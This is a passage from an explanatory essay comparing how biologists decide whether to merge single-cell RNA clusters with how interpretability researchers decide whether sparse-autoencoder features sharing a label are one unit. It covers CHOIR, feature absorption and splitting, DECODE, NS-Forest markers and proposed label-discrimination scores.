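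DenAdel and colleagues first tested their program on simulated cells. Seurat's default settings gave four clusters whether there was one true type or three, while their program found the correct number both times. They then compared it with sc-SHC and a third program, CHOIR, on 20 mouse tissues labelled by human annotators. They scored agreement with the labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement, and their program scored highest in 17 tissues. In limb muscle, which has six labelled types, it found six clusters and scored 0.97, with all the satellite cells in one cluster and all the mesenchymal stem cells in another. On the same tissue, sc-SHC found 8 clusters and scored 0.74, and CHOIR found 16 and scored 0.40. The published version of the paper, *Artificial variables help to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA sequencing* (2025), renames the program from "callback"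 to "recall".

This comparison can't settle whether clusters with the same name are one type, because the scoring treats them as one. A program loses points for dividing any group of cells that the annotators gave a single name. If satellite cells came in two types, a program that separated them would score worse than one that grouped them together.

### Splitting finely and then merging

Analysts usually make too many clusters on purpose and then merge those without distinct markers. Sant, Mucke and Corces (2025), in *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*, describe how subjective this has become, with analysts trying several resolutions, picking the one that fits their intuition, and then merging or subdividing clusters by hand. Analysts are therefore more likely to keep a subtype they expected than one they did not.

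The marker rule can also fail in both directions. Double-dipping gives spurious markers even to clusters that should merge, while two real subtypes may share their top markers, as the kidney subtypes did, and look like one. An analyst may also merge a rare subtype with a larger one because the rare one has too few cells for a difference to reach significance. Suppose a gene is active in 60% of the rare subtype's cells and in 30% of the larger subtype's 2,000 cells. The difference is highly significant if the rare cluster has 150 cells, but with 15 the p-value is about 0.01, which is not significant after correcting for tests on 2,000 genes.

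CHOIR uses a statistical test, rather than the analyst's judgement, to decide whether to merge two clusters. It divides the cells into a tree of clusters until they are clearly over-clustered, then works back up the tree, starting with the most similar pairs. For each pair, it trains one set of classifiers to tell the two clusters apart and another set on the same cells with the labels shuffled. If the real labels are no easier to learn than the shuffled ones, it merges the pair. This doesn't fully remove the bias from using the same data to form and test clusters, known as double-dipping, since clusters made from noise can still be easier to learn than shuffled labels. A walkthrough of the software, *CHOIR: A principled approach to clustering single-cell data*, mentions count splitting as an optional safeguard.

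In tests by Sant and colleagues, CHOIR consistently found just one cluster in each of 25 simulated datasets that had a single population. It was also the only one of six programs to separate all 190 cancer cell lines in a pooled dataset, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's annotation. With default settings, the other five programs, including sc-SHC, put different lines in the same cluster.

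Sant and colleagues also tested for over-clustering by grouping about 160,000 human blood cells by RNA alone, then comparing neighbouring clusters by their levels of 228 surface proteins. CHOIR found the most clusters without splitting any cells into neighbouring clusters that had the same protein levels. If two clusters don't differ in these proteins, that is only moderate evidence for merging them, since 228 proteins can't capture everything that distinguishes cells. But because the programs didn't use the proteins to form the clusters, a protein difference is good evidence for keeping two clusters apart. The same kind of data could show whether CHOIR's 16 clusters in limb muscle were too many.

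*Identifying cell states in single-cell RNA-seq data at statistically maximal resolution* takes fine splitting further. It finds the finest division that the counts support, and then repeatedly merges the two groups for which

$$\frac{\text{likelihood of the data with the groups merged}}{\text{likelihood of the data with the groups separate}}$$

is highest. At the finest level this ratio is below 1 for every pair, so each merger loses some real detail. The merged groups often resemble the cell types that other researchers had named in the same data. Many named types may therefore contain several distinguishable states, and in those cases two clusters can correctly share a name without being identical.

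### What merging can erase

Sant and colleagues found that Cytocipher, a cautious program, can miss real cell types. In the blood data, it never produced clusters without protein differences, but at every setting it failed to separate out naive T cells, which have not yet met their target, and a rare type of dendritic cell that helps start T cell responses. Significance tests are known to have trouble with rare types. Keefe and colleagues (2023) found in *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* that SigClust, a pioneering test of whether clusters are real, often misses real clusters when one is much larger than the other. CHOIR can typically find clusters of 20 to 30 cells, even when they make up less than 0.05% of a dataset.

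Correcting for technical differences between cells can also remove real differences. CHOIR compares only cells that were processed together, in the same batch. It merges two clusters if they have very few cells from a shared batch, which is sensible if the batches contain the same kinds of cells. But in Nissen and colleagues' experiment, each dose of TNF-α had its own sample. If an analyst had entered those samples as batches, CHOIR might have merged RGL-like 2 with RGL-like 1 and hidden the effect the experiment was designed to find.

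Graded states cause a different problem. If cells mature gradually and a program splits them into an early and a late cluster, the clusters do differ, and a perfect test with enough cells would detect the difference. It would also detect a difference if the split were slightly earlier or later. A significant result therefore shows that the cells vary, but not that there are two types or that the boundary is in the right place.

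*Phiclust* (Mircea, Hochane and colleagues, 2022) measures variation within a cluster without first choosing how to divide it. It calculates how strong a shared pattern of gene activity random noise alone could produce, and treats any stronger pattern as real structure. The score runs from 0, where the variation is consistent with noise, to 1, where subgroups should be easy to separate. An annotator could merge two clusters with the same name and check whether the result scores above 0. A score above 0 would not necessarily mean the merged cluster contains separate cell types, because cell division and stress can also create structure within a single type. In one test on mixtures of RNA from three cell lines, the main pattern within a cluster followed the total amount of RNA measured.

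Merging clusters does less harm if it can be undone. CHOIR records every comparison it makes and the genes that best separated each pair of clusters. An annotator can then give two clusters one name and keep the original clusters under it, in case later evidence shows they should be separate.

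## Deciding whether features with the same label are one unit

Someone who finds two features labelled "plural nouns" can merge them, keep them separate within a group, or write more precise labels. The choice depends on why the features share the label. Four reasons are common, and comparing the features' directions, activations and example texts helps to identify which applies.

| Reason for the shared label | Directions | Activations | Examples side by side | What to do |
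|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | Almost the same | Mostly on the same tokens | No visible difference | Merge |
| Meaningful sub-concepts | Often similar | Mostly on different tokens | A difference that a reader can name | Group, and add the difference to each label |
| Arbitrary fragments of one concept | Similar or not | On different tokens | One feature has gaps that the other fills | Group, and note the gaps |
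| Distinct features with a vague label | Usually dissimilar | Little overlap | Two different patterns, or none | Relabel, or leave unlabelled |

### Features with similar directions

The cheapest comparison uses only the two directions, $w_i$ and $w_j$. Their cosine similarity is

$$c = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_j \rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It also gives a rough price for merging. Suppose someone replaces two directions of equal length with a single one halfway between them. On a token where only one of the old features was active, the new direction can't fully reproduce the old contribution. It leaves an error of at least $(1-c)/2$ of that contribution's squared length. This is 0.5% when $c$ is 0.99, 15% when it is 0.7, and 30% when it is 0.4.

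Two features with similar directions do not necessarily activate on the same tokens, and training tends to prevent them from doing so. If two features always activated together with equal strength, one feature could replace both by using the sum of their directions. In a top-$k$ SAE, this would free one of the $k$ places for another feature. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the usual training objective does not discourage two features from having the same direction if they activate on different tokens. They call this pattern feature sharding. For example, several features might share a model's direction for colour, each active only when colour comes up in one kind of context.

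Zhang and Wang found a real case in an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M. One feature activates on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In a sample of text, the first activated on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but both activated on only 7 of the 366 tokens where either was active (2%). They then added equal amounts of each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts, at places where neither feature was active. Both directions usually raised the model's score for the same next word, and the two patterns of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

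A labeller would see one unit here from the output alone, but two from the activating texts alone. Merging them would discard the easily named difference between "the" and "whose". It is better to group them under a label for their shared effect and note where each one activates.

Among pairs with similar directions, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% activate at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's activations lie largely inside the other's, as we would expect of a general feature and a special case of it. A rule that merged features by direction alone would therefore be wrong for more than a third of such pairs. Similar directions are still useful for choosing which pairs to inspect. The best features to start with are those that account for most of the activation, because in the median SAE the top quarter by this measure had 1.64 times as many partners with similar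 directions as the average active feature.

### Splits that follow a concept and splits that do not

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrower features often replace one broad feature. They call this feature splitting. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

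Some splits cause little trouble. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word, and found one for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Either could be given the label "starts with L". The label would be correct for both, and adding the case would distinguish them.

To detect such splits, they measured how well features predict a known concept. The standard measure, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of a feature's activations that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct tokens on which it activates:

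$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

"A is for Absorption" trained a classifier to recognise words starting with a given letter, first from the single most useful feature, then from the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, the paper counted that feature as part of a split. Adding the second feature clearly raised F1 for "L", but extra features made little difference for "N".

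Absorption is a less benign kind of split. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It activated on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short", which had a feature of its own. The gap saves a feature. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for everything else about the word "short". With a separate feature for each, the SAE needs two active features to represent the word. If the "short" feature has the direction $s + t$ instead, the "starts with S" feature can stay off:

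$$1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot t \;=\; 0 \cdot s + 1 \cdot (s + t).$$

Both sides give the same reconstruction, but the right-hand side uses one feature instead of two, and training rewards SAEs for using fewer features. The "short" feature has absorbed the direction for the letter.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses the absorbed first-letter direction. They asked the model to name the first letter of "short" and switched features off one at a time. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer, but it no longer mattered once they had removed the letter's direction from that feature. They also reproduced absorption in simulated data with four known concepts. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only in the presence of another, the feature for the general concept stopped activating on the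 special case.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption could easily affect "plural nouns" too. A general plural-noun feature might stay off for "children" and "people" because two narrower features cover those words, and a labeller might call all three features "plural nouns". Their activations would not overlap at all, but this would be a result of training and would not show that the features represent unrelated concepts. Merging them would lose the information in the narrower features about their particular words. It makes more sense to group them and label the general feature "plural nouns, except 'children' and 'people'".

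The usual detection score is unlikely to reveal such exceptions. If the judge's negative examples are randomly chosen texts, few will contain the missing word. The absorption measure works only for concepts like first letters, where a researcher can list the right tokens in advance. It also misses cases where the general feature activates weakly or several features share the absorbed direction, so Chanin and colleagues regard their rates as underestimates.

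### Comparing features side by side

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents software for finding bad splits without a known concept to test against. The paper extends the idea of absorption to what it calls incoherent splitting, in which two features divide one concept without a clear conceptual boundary. Each feature can look fine on its own, so the software shows them in pairs.

They applied it to all 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 activating texts, covering all levels of strength, and labels from three language models. The software first paired features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. It passed features with no such partner straight to the next stage. An expert then compared the example texts of selected pairs and judged whether each split was coherent. As the expert worked, a classifier learned from these judgements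 and extended them to the remaining pairs, using eight numbers per pair that described how similar the two directions were and how the features activated.

Two more stages dealt with single features. The expert decided whether the three labels described a feature well. If they did not, the expert decided whether the labels left out a pattern in the text's form, left out its context, or failed because the feature had no coherent pattern. The same kind of classifier extended these decisions to the full dictionary.

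Three researchers with experience of interpretability each completed the process in about two hours.

| Final category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Labels missed a pattern in the text's form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels missed the context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy, with no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

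In one of the incoherent pairs, one feature activates on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other activates only on "state". The first seems to cover every such word except "state". Expert 1 judged this boundary arbitrary, although each label was accurate for its own feature.

The features for "state" and for other words starting with "sta" closely resemble the pair "short" and "starts with S". In both pairs, a common word has its own feature, and a more general feature misses that word. It is debatable whether the boundary is arbitrary. A feature for "state" is reasonable because the word has its own meanings, but a feature for all the other "sta" words is odd. Relabelling the general feature "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'" would show the exception, which merging the two features would hide.

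On these counts, incoherent splitting affects at most 0.35% of the dictionary, but that figure is probably too low. To check the experts, Kim and colleagues took the 233 features that at least one expert had put in a final category by hand, and one of the researchers carefully made reference labels for them with help from a language model. Judged against those labels, the experts found only 23% to 44% of the features with incoherent splitting in individual sessions, while a rule based only on score thresholds found 77%. The screen at 0.40 could also miss absorption. The direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that best predicted an initial "s", so it would probably not pair with the "starts with S" feature. Even so, four times the highest count would be only 228 features, or 1.4% of the dictionary. Incoherent splitting between features with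 similar directions therefore looks uncommon in this SAE, though larger dictionaries may have more.

Noisy features are a much bigger category, making up 43% to 46% of the dictionary. If two of them share a label, it is probably because the labelling model was required to produce a label and produced a broad phrase. In that case, the shared label is not evidence that the features are related, and it would be more honest to leave both unlabelled until someone finds a pattern. Some may have a pattern that this process could not reveal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their noisy category may include features that respond to several unrelated things, and features that make sense only through their effect on the model's output.

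These percentages depend heavily on the classifier, because each expert put only 85 to 106 features in a final category by hand. The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which averages F1 over the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's labels for other features scored 0.23 to 0.29. Random guessing would average at most about 0.2. Pooling all three experts' labels raised the overall score from about 0.4 to 0.62, mainly because it replaced many of the classifier's labels with human ones.

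The software deliberately sends ambiguous cases to the experts, so the reference features were harder than average and the classifier may do better on the rest. The reference labels also reflect one researcher's reading of the categories. All three experts found a similar share of noisy features, which supports the overall finding. For any particular pair, though, a labeller should trust only the judgement of someone who has looked at the examples, and preferably of more than one person.

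Whether people read the label or the examples first also matters. Expert 2 read the machine-written labels first and rejected one feature because few examples seemed to fit the word "missing". On a closer look, the expert found phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. Two labellers who start from the same label could likewise see features as the same when they would not have done so from the texts alone.

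### No agreed number of units

A biologist who merges clusters usually assumes that the tissue has a definite number of cell types. Interpretability researchers had similarly hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain each of the model's true features exactly once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size provides a unique and complete list of units that don't divide further.

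Their first method, SAE stitching, tests whether an SAE's set of features is complete. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the inserted feature had to replace an old one. The two cases were roughly separated by a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the nearest old feature, with new information below that threshold. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One of them activated on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no similar feature.

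Many of the remaining features were finer versions of old ones, but some resembled several old features at once. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with just the "blue square" feature. This representation is sparser, but its units are less basic. If a labeller labelled both the "blue square" and "blue circle" features "blue", the label would be true of both, but merging them would still be wrong.

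The second method, the meta-SAE, tests whether features divide further. Leask and colleagues took a dictionary of 49,152 features and trained another SAE on its directions, expressing each direction as a sum of a few items from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein divided into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled features in dictionaries of about the same size as the meta-SAE. But they explained only 55% of the variation among the original directions.

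Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, much as the Bioconductor handbook advises for clustering resolution. They tested two models and did not test very large dictionaries. They leave open whether another method could find a canonical set of features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they proved that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, SAEs of increasing size should recover more and more of them, starting with the most common. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE.

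They also found that a general feature can disappear and then return as the dictionary grows. In the 512-feature dictionary for one model, a feature for words starting with "a" activated on 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, the best match activated on only 24% of them, because "ab" words now had their own feature. With 131,072 features, the dictionary had separate features for "a" and "ab", and the "a" feature activated on 95% of "ab" words. The general feature no longer disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more active features per text.

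This suggests retraining the SAE as an alternative to merging. If two features share a label because the SAE was too small or too sparse, retraining may separate the general concept from the special case more cleanly than any edit to the dictionary could. But the result doesn't settle the wider dispute. About 3,000 features from the 4,096-feature dictionary persist, equal to around 2% of the largest dictionary, and their persistence is little evidence about the other 98%. It is also not yet known whether the pattern holds for the activations inside a chatbot's layers, which most feature labels describe.

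### Tests of relevance and tests against an untrained model

Existing statistical tests for features address other questions. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) adapted knockoffs, the artificial negative controls that DenAdel and colleagues used for genes. The study ran an SAE with 32,768 features for the small model Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. It kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and made an artificial copy of each. The copies preserve the correlations between features but carry no extra information about the reviews.

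A classifier then used the real features and their copies to predict whether a review was positive. Each feature's score is the absolute weight the classifier gave it minus the absolute weight it gave the copy. The threshold comes from the more conservative knockoff rule, which adds 1 to the numerator of the estimated proportion of false selections and limits that estimate to 0.1. This aims to keep false selections to about 10% on average. The rule selected 129 of the 512 features, so at most 11 can have scored at or below the negative of the threshold.

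Selection means that a feature helps predict sentiment in these reviews. A feature for French verbs could be real and still have nothing to do with whether someone liked a film, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. The guarantee also relies on modeling the activations as normally distributed, which is a poor fit because most of them are zero.

The test is even less informative about two features with the same label. If both pass, they might represent two aspects of sentiment or overlap heavily. If they are near-duplicates, the classifier may put nearly all the weight on one, and the other can fail because it adds little information. A merge test would have to predict which of the two features is active instead of whether the review is positive.

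Good label scores can't show that two features are worth keeping separate either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on untrained copies with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and asked a judge to use each label to decide whether marked tokens were ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the random models' labels scored about as well as the trained models' labels. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave the same word a different random vector each time it appeared.

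Random networks can produce labellable features because their input already has structure. The word "the" gets the same starting vector every time, and a random network largely preserves that regularity, so an SAE can find a feature for "the". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features in random models tended to concentrate on one word or a few, while those in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

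Label scores do sometimes separate trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found this in 2023 with a single-layer model, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smaller models than in their larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where useful concepts are often rare words that even a random network can keep apart. A randomised model is therefore a useful baseline for testing whether a feature reflects learning, but not for testing whether two features are one unit, because a random network can also keep "the" and "whose" apart.

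### What a merge test for features would need

The tests for cell clusters check whether two groups differ by more than noise would produce. That comparison is wrong for features because an SAE computes every activation from a fixed formula. Two features with different encoder weights will respond differently to some text, and with enough text, almost any pair would eventually test as significantly different. A merge test for features therefore needs a standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

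Deciding whether two features are one unit also requires evidence from outside the SAE. Training pushes related features onto separate tokens, so their separate activations aren't independent evidence that they are different units. Marker genes have the same problem when they come from the data that formed the clusters. For blood cells, surface proteins provided an outside check. For features, a program that tags grammar, or a reader who hasn't seen the activations, could record properties of each text, and researchers could then test whether those properties predict which of the two features is active. Even perfect prediction would not be enough. The rule "is the word 'state'?" perfectly predicts which of the two "sta" features is active, but people could still dispute whether that rule matters.

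The model's behaviour can help to decide whether two features with the same label are one unit. Researchers could add each direction to the same prompts, as Zhang and Wang did, and compare the effects on the output. They could then replace the two features with a merged one that has a stated direction and activation rule, and measure how much worse the reconstruction and the model's predictions become. Cell biologists have no equivalent step, since pooling two clusters doesn't change the cells.

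Finally, researchers need pairs that should merge, to measure how often the test wrongly keeps them apart. For cell clusters, simulating a single population provides such pairs. For features, a researcher could split the activations of one well-understood feature in two by an irrelevant rule, such as whether the token is at an odd or even position in the text. A sound test should merge the halves. It should also keep "starts with lowercase l" and "starts with uppercase L" apart for someone studying capital letters, but might reasonably merge them for someone studying spelling.

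## Writing labels that separate a unit from its neighbours

When an annotator keeps two similar cell clusters separate, each cluster needs a label that fits it and doesn't fit the other. The usual marker test is poorly suited to this, because the genes it ranks highest are often shared with the most similar clusters. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish classification markers, which can be used to sort cells into the right types, from genes whose activity merely differs on average between types. A classification marker is active in most cells of its type and has little or no activity in other types. It also belongs to a set of genes chosen for how well they classify cells in combination.

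### How NS-Forest chooses markers

Their program, NS-Forest, looks for the smallest such combination for each cluster. It starts from cells that already have cluster labels and calculates the median activity of every gene in every cluster. From these medians it computes a binary expression score, which is high when a gene is on in the target cluster and off elsewhere. Let $m_T$ be the gene's median in the target, $m_i$ its median in another cluster $i$, and $n$ the number of clusters. The score is

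$$B = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \ne T} \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{m_i}{m_T}\right).$$

Suppose the median is 4 in the target and 0, 0, 1 and 4 in the four other clusters. The terms of the sum are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, so the score is 2.75/4, or 0.69. The last cluster adds nothing because the gene can't separate it from the target.

Version 4.0 of the program keeps only genes that score at least two standard deviations above the mean, which left 1% to 7% of the genes in three test datasets. For each cluster, it then trains a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that learn to tell the cluster's cells from all others. Each tree chooses from random selections of genes, so with tens of thousands of candidates, the best genes might rarely appear in those selections. Removing low-scoring genes first makes that less likely. The program ranks genes by how much they help the trees, then re-ranks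 the top genes by binary expression score to get a short list.

For each gene on the short list, a decision tree with a single split finds the activity threshold that best separates the target's cells from the rest. The program then tries every combination of these genes. It assigns a cell to the cluster only if the cell passes the threshold for every gene in the combination, and it keeps the combination with the highest F-beta score:

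$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

Here $P$ and $R$ are precision and recall, as in the F1 score, which is the case $\beta = 1$. NS-Forest uses 0.5, which gives precision more weight, because sequencing often fails to pick up RNA from an active gene and some misses are therefore unavoidable. With $h$ hits, $f$ false alarms and $m$ misses, the formula becomes

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,h}{1.25\,h + f + 0.25\,m},$$

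so one false alarm costs as much as four misses.

Suppose that each cluster has 100 cells in the earlier kidney dataset, which has three subtypes of proximal tubule cell. Gene A is active in 90 cells of each subtype. Gene B is active in 5 cells of an unrelated type and 60 cells of the subtype that needs a label. If the two genes vary independently within that subtype, both are active in 54 of its cells.

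| Markers required | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 90 | 180 | 10 | 0.38 |
| Gene B | 60 | 5 | 40 | 0.83 |
| Genes A and B | 54 | 0 | 46 | 0.85 |

Gene A ranked first in the ordinary marker test, but it has a far lower F-beta score alone than gene B does. The two together score slightly higher than gene B alone. Gene B rules out the other two subtypes, and gene A rules out the five unrelated cells.

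### Results on brain and lung cells

Liu and colleagues tested NS-Forest on about 16,000 cell nuclei from one region of the human cortex, which earlier researchers had divided into 75 types. Version 4.0 selected 167 markers, an average of just over two per type. These came from 147 different genes, because some genes appeared in more than one combination. Such a gene can't identify a type by itself, but the whole combination may.

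In *FR-Match*, Zhang, Aevermann and colleagues (2020) call the resulting pattern a "barcode". In a related dataset from the outermost layer of the cortex, 34 markers together distinguish 16 clusters. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that an especially low F-beta score may indicate over-clustering, since it is hard to find specific markers for two arbitrary halves of one cell type.

Liu and colleagues designed version 4.0 to do better on closely related types, where earlier versions were weak. They measured this with the on-target fraction, a gene's median activity in the target divided by the sum of its medians in all clusters. If a gene has medians of 4, 0, 0, 1 and 4, and the target's median is 4, the fraction is 4/9, or 0.44. The new filter raised the median on-target fraction in three groups of related neurons. The gain was statistically significant only in the largest group, 21 types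 of neuron that produce a signalling molecule called VIP. The other groups had five and six types, so a real gain would be hard to detect.

Across all 75 types, precision rose while the median F-beta score fell slightly. An even stricter filter made the markers more exclusive in two of the groups and less exclusive in the third. Median precision and F-beta both fell, because the filter removed genes whose expression level helps distinguish types even though they are not simply on or off.

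The binary expression score averages over all the other clusters, which partly explains the difficulty with close relatives. Among 75 types, a gene equally active in the target and its nearest relative, and off everywhere else, scores 73/74, or 0.99, although its on-target fraction is only 0.5. The chosen markers had an average binary expression score of 0.971, so many of them could be shared with one neighbour. An annotator who needs to separate a few subtypes can get a more useful score by comparing only those subtypes. If the kidney dataset contained only the three tubule subtypes, gene A would score 0.

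The Human Lung Cell Atlas team similarly chose markers within progressively narrower groups of cells. Liu and colleagues compared that list with four others on 13 lung cell types. NS-Forest had the highest median F-beta score, 0.80, and the atlas team's list came second with 0.65. A list from Azimuth, an annotation website that uses the ordinary marker test, scored 0.18.

This comparison favours NS-Forest, which chose its markers from the same cells and to maximise the same score. The scoring also requires a cell to pass the threshold for every listed gene, and Azimuth lists eight to ten genes for each type. If each of ten genes independently passed in 80% of a type's cells, only 11% of the cells would pass all ten. All five lists had a median precision of at least 0.89, so the low scores came mainly from missed cells. A biologist who treated Azimuth's genes as cumulative evidence, without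 requiring all of them, would probably miss far fewer cells.

### Markers depend on the comparison set

A marker can become better or worse at identifying a cell type even if the cells of that type don't change. Lhx1 became a much more specific marker of Cajal–Retzius cells when Tan and colleagues narrowed an atlas of more than four million mouse brain cells to the hippocampus, where most of the Cajal–Retzius cells that survive into adulthood are found.

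A marker's F-beta score can be much lower across the whole brain than within one region. For example, a marker with 60 hits, 5 false alarms and 40 misses within one region scores 0.83. If the gene is also active in 235 cells elsewhere in the brain, the marker scores 0.23 across the whole brain.

Each score is correct for its purpose. A microscopist with a slice of hippocampus only has to rule out the other cells in the slice, but needs a gene that stands out from the background. Someone sequencing cells can use subtler differences, but often has to rule out cells from a large and varied sample. Markers also differ between species. A list of markers is therefore incomplete unless it includes the species, the tissue and the clusters the annotator compared. Someone labelling features likewise needs to state in the label which features they compared.

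### What detection scores miss

Feature labellers do not regularly use any equivalent of NS-Forest. They usually judge a label by its detection score, which does not take other features into account.

McCann sets out the consequence as a proposition. Let $E(f)$ be the label of feature $f$, and let $S$ be any score that depends only on the label and on which texts in a test set $T$ activate the feature. If features $f$ and $g$ activate on exactly the same texts in $T$, and $E(f) = E(g)$, then

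$$S(f, E(f), T) = S(g, E(g), T).$$

The proof is immediate, because both sides are calculated from the same inputs.

The premise that two features activate on exactly the same texts limits what this can show. No description of those texts could separate such features, so treating them alike is not a flaw in the score. Most features that share a label presumably differ on some texts, so their detection scores can differ too. McCann concedes that the premise is strong, but argues that features with the same label will tend to activate together, since otherwise an expert would have labelled them differently. That is doubtful, because training can push related features onto separate tokens, as happens in absorption.

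The weakness of detection scores has more to do with the choice of texts. Suppose one feature activates on texts about European rivers and another on texts about Asian rivers, and both are labelled "rivers". For each feature, the judge sees 50 activating texts and 50 random ones, and one of the random texts is about a river on another continent. A judge that picks every text about a river will be right on 99 of the 100 texts for both features. The two features never activate together, so the proposition doesn't apply to them, but their scores still don't show that the label fails to distinguish them. If 25 of the 50 non-activating texts were about rivers on other continents, the same judge would be right on only 75. Detection scoring therefore fails to reveal shared labels when the non-activating texts are too easy to tell from the activating ones, not by construction, as McCann claims.

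### Scoring a label against named neighbours

McCann proposes a discrimination score that uses particular other features as the comparison set. For each feature $f$, a program selects the $k$ features whose activations overlap with it most. It measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. For each neighbour $g$, it then draws pairs of texts, in which $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge sees only the label of $f$ and estimates how likely each text is to activate $f$. If $J(t, E(f))$ is that estimate and $\mathcal{D}(f)$ is the set of neighbours, the score is

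$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{D}(f)} \Pr\big[\,J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\,\big].$$

Suppose $f$ is the feature for European rivers. One neighbour activates on river shipping anywhere, and another on European cities. In a pair for the shipping feature, $t^+$ might describe a flood on the Loire and $t^-$ a barge on the Mississippi. The label "rivers" fits both texts, so the judge can only guess. With four pairs for each neighbour, three possible labels might score as follows.

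| Label for $f$ | Correct against river shipping | Correct against European cities | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rivers" | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.75 |
| "Europe" | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| "rivers in Europe" | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

As with genes A and B, each part of the best label rules out a neighbour that the other part lets through.

The definition counts a pair as correct only if $t^+$ gets the strictly higher estimate, so ties count as failures. McCann expects a label that is true of both features to score about 0.5 against that neighbour, but if the judge gave both texts exactly 90% every time, the label would score 0. A label that fits the neighbour better than the feature itself would also score 0, so a reader could not tell a vague label from a wrong one. Giving half a point for each tie would solve this.

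The score is also undefined for some pairs of features. If $f$ activates only where $g$ does, no text can serve as $t^+$. Such pairs may be fairly common, given the nested features that Zhang and Wang found. For the narrower feature, $t^+$ could instead be a text that activates both features. "Rivers in Europe" should still lead the judge to prefer the Loire to the Mississippi, even if a general river feature activates on both. No text can serve as $t^-$ for the general feature, so the score can't test its label against the narrower feature.

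The choice of neighbours matters even more. The features for European and Asian rivers never activate on the same text, so their Jaccard similarity is 0 and neither would count as the other's neighbour. The score would leave out some of the features most likely to share a label. McCann mentions choosing neighbours by the similarity of their directions instead, and conjectures that labels would rank in much the same order. A safer test would include some neighbours chosen by activation, some by direction, and some that already have the same label. Neuronpedia's feature pages list the features with the most similar directions, so candidates are easy to find.

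McCann suggests using four pairs for each of eight neighbours, and estimates that this would take about 32 times as much work as a detection score. The real difference is probably much smaller, because 32 pairs require 64 judgements and a detection score can easily take dozens. If the pairs are independent, a label that is no better than guessing will usually score between 0.33 and 0.67 on 32 pairs, so the result is precise enough to catch useless labels but too noisy to rank good ones.

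McCann did not run the discrimination score on any labels, so it is unknown how well existing labels would score or whether a judge model can reliably make such fine distinctions.

### Dividing by the size of the label group

McCann also proposes a penalty that needs no new judgements. It divides each label's detection score by the number of features that carry the label:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = \frac{S_{\text{det}}}{g(f)}.$$

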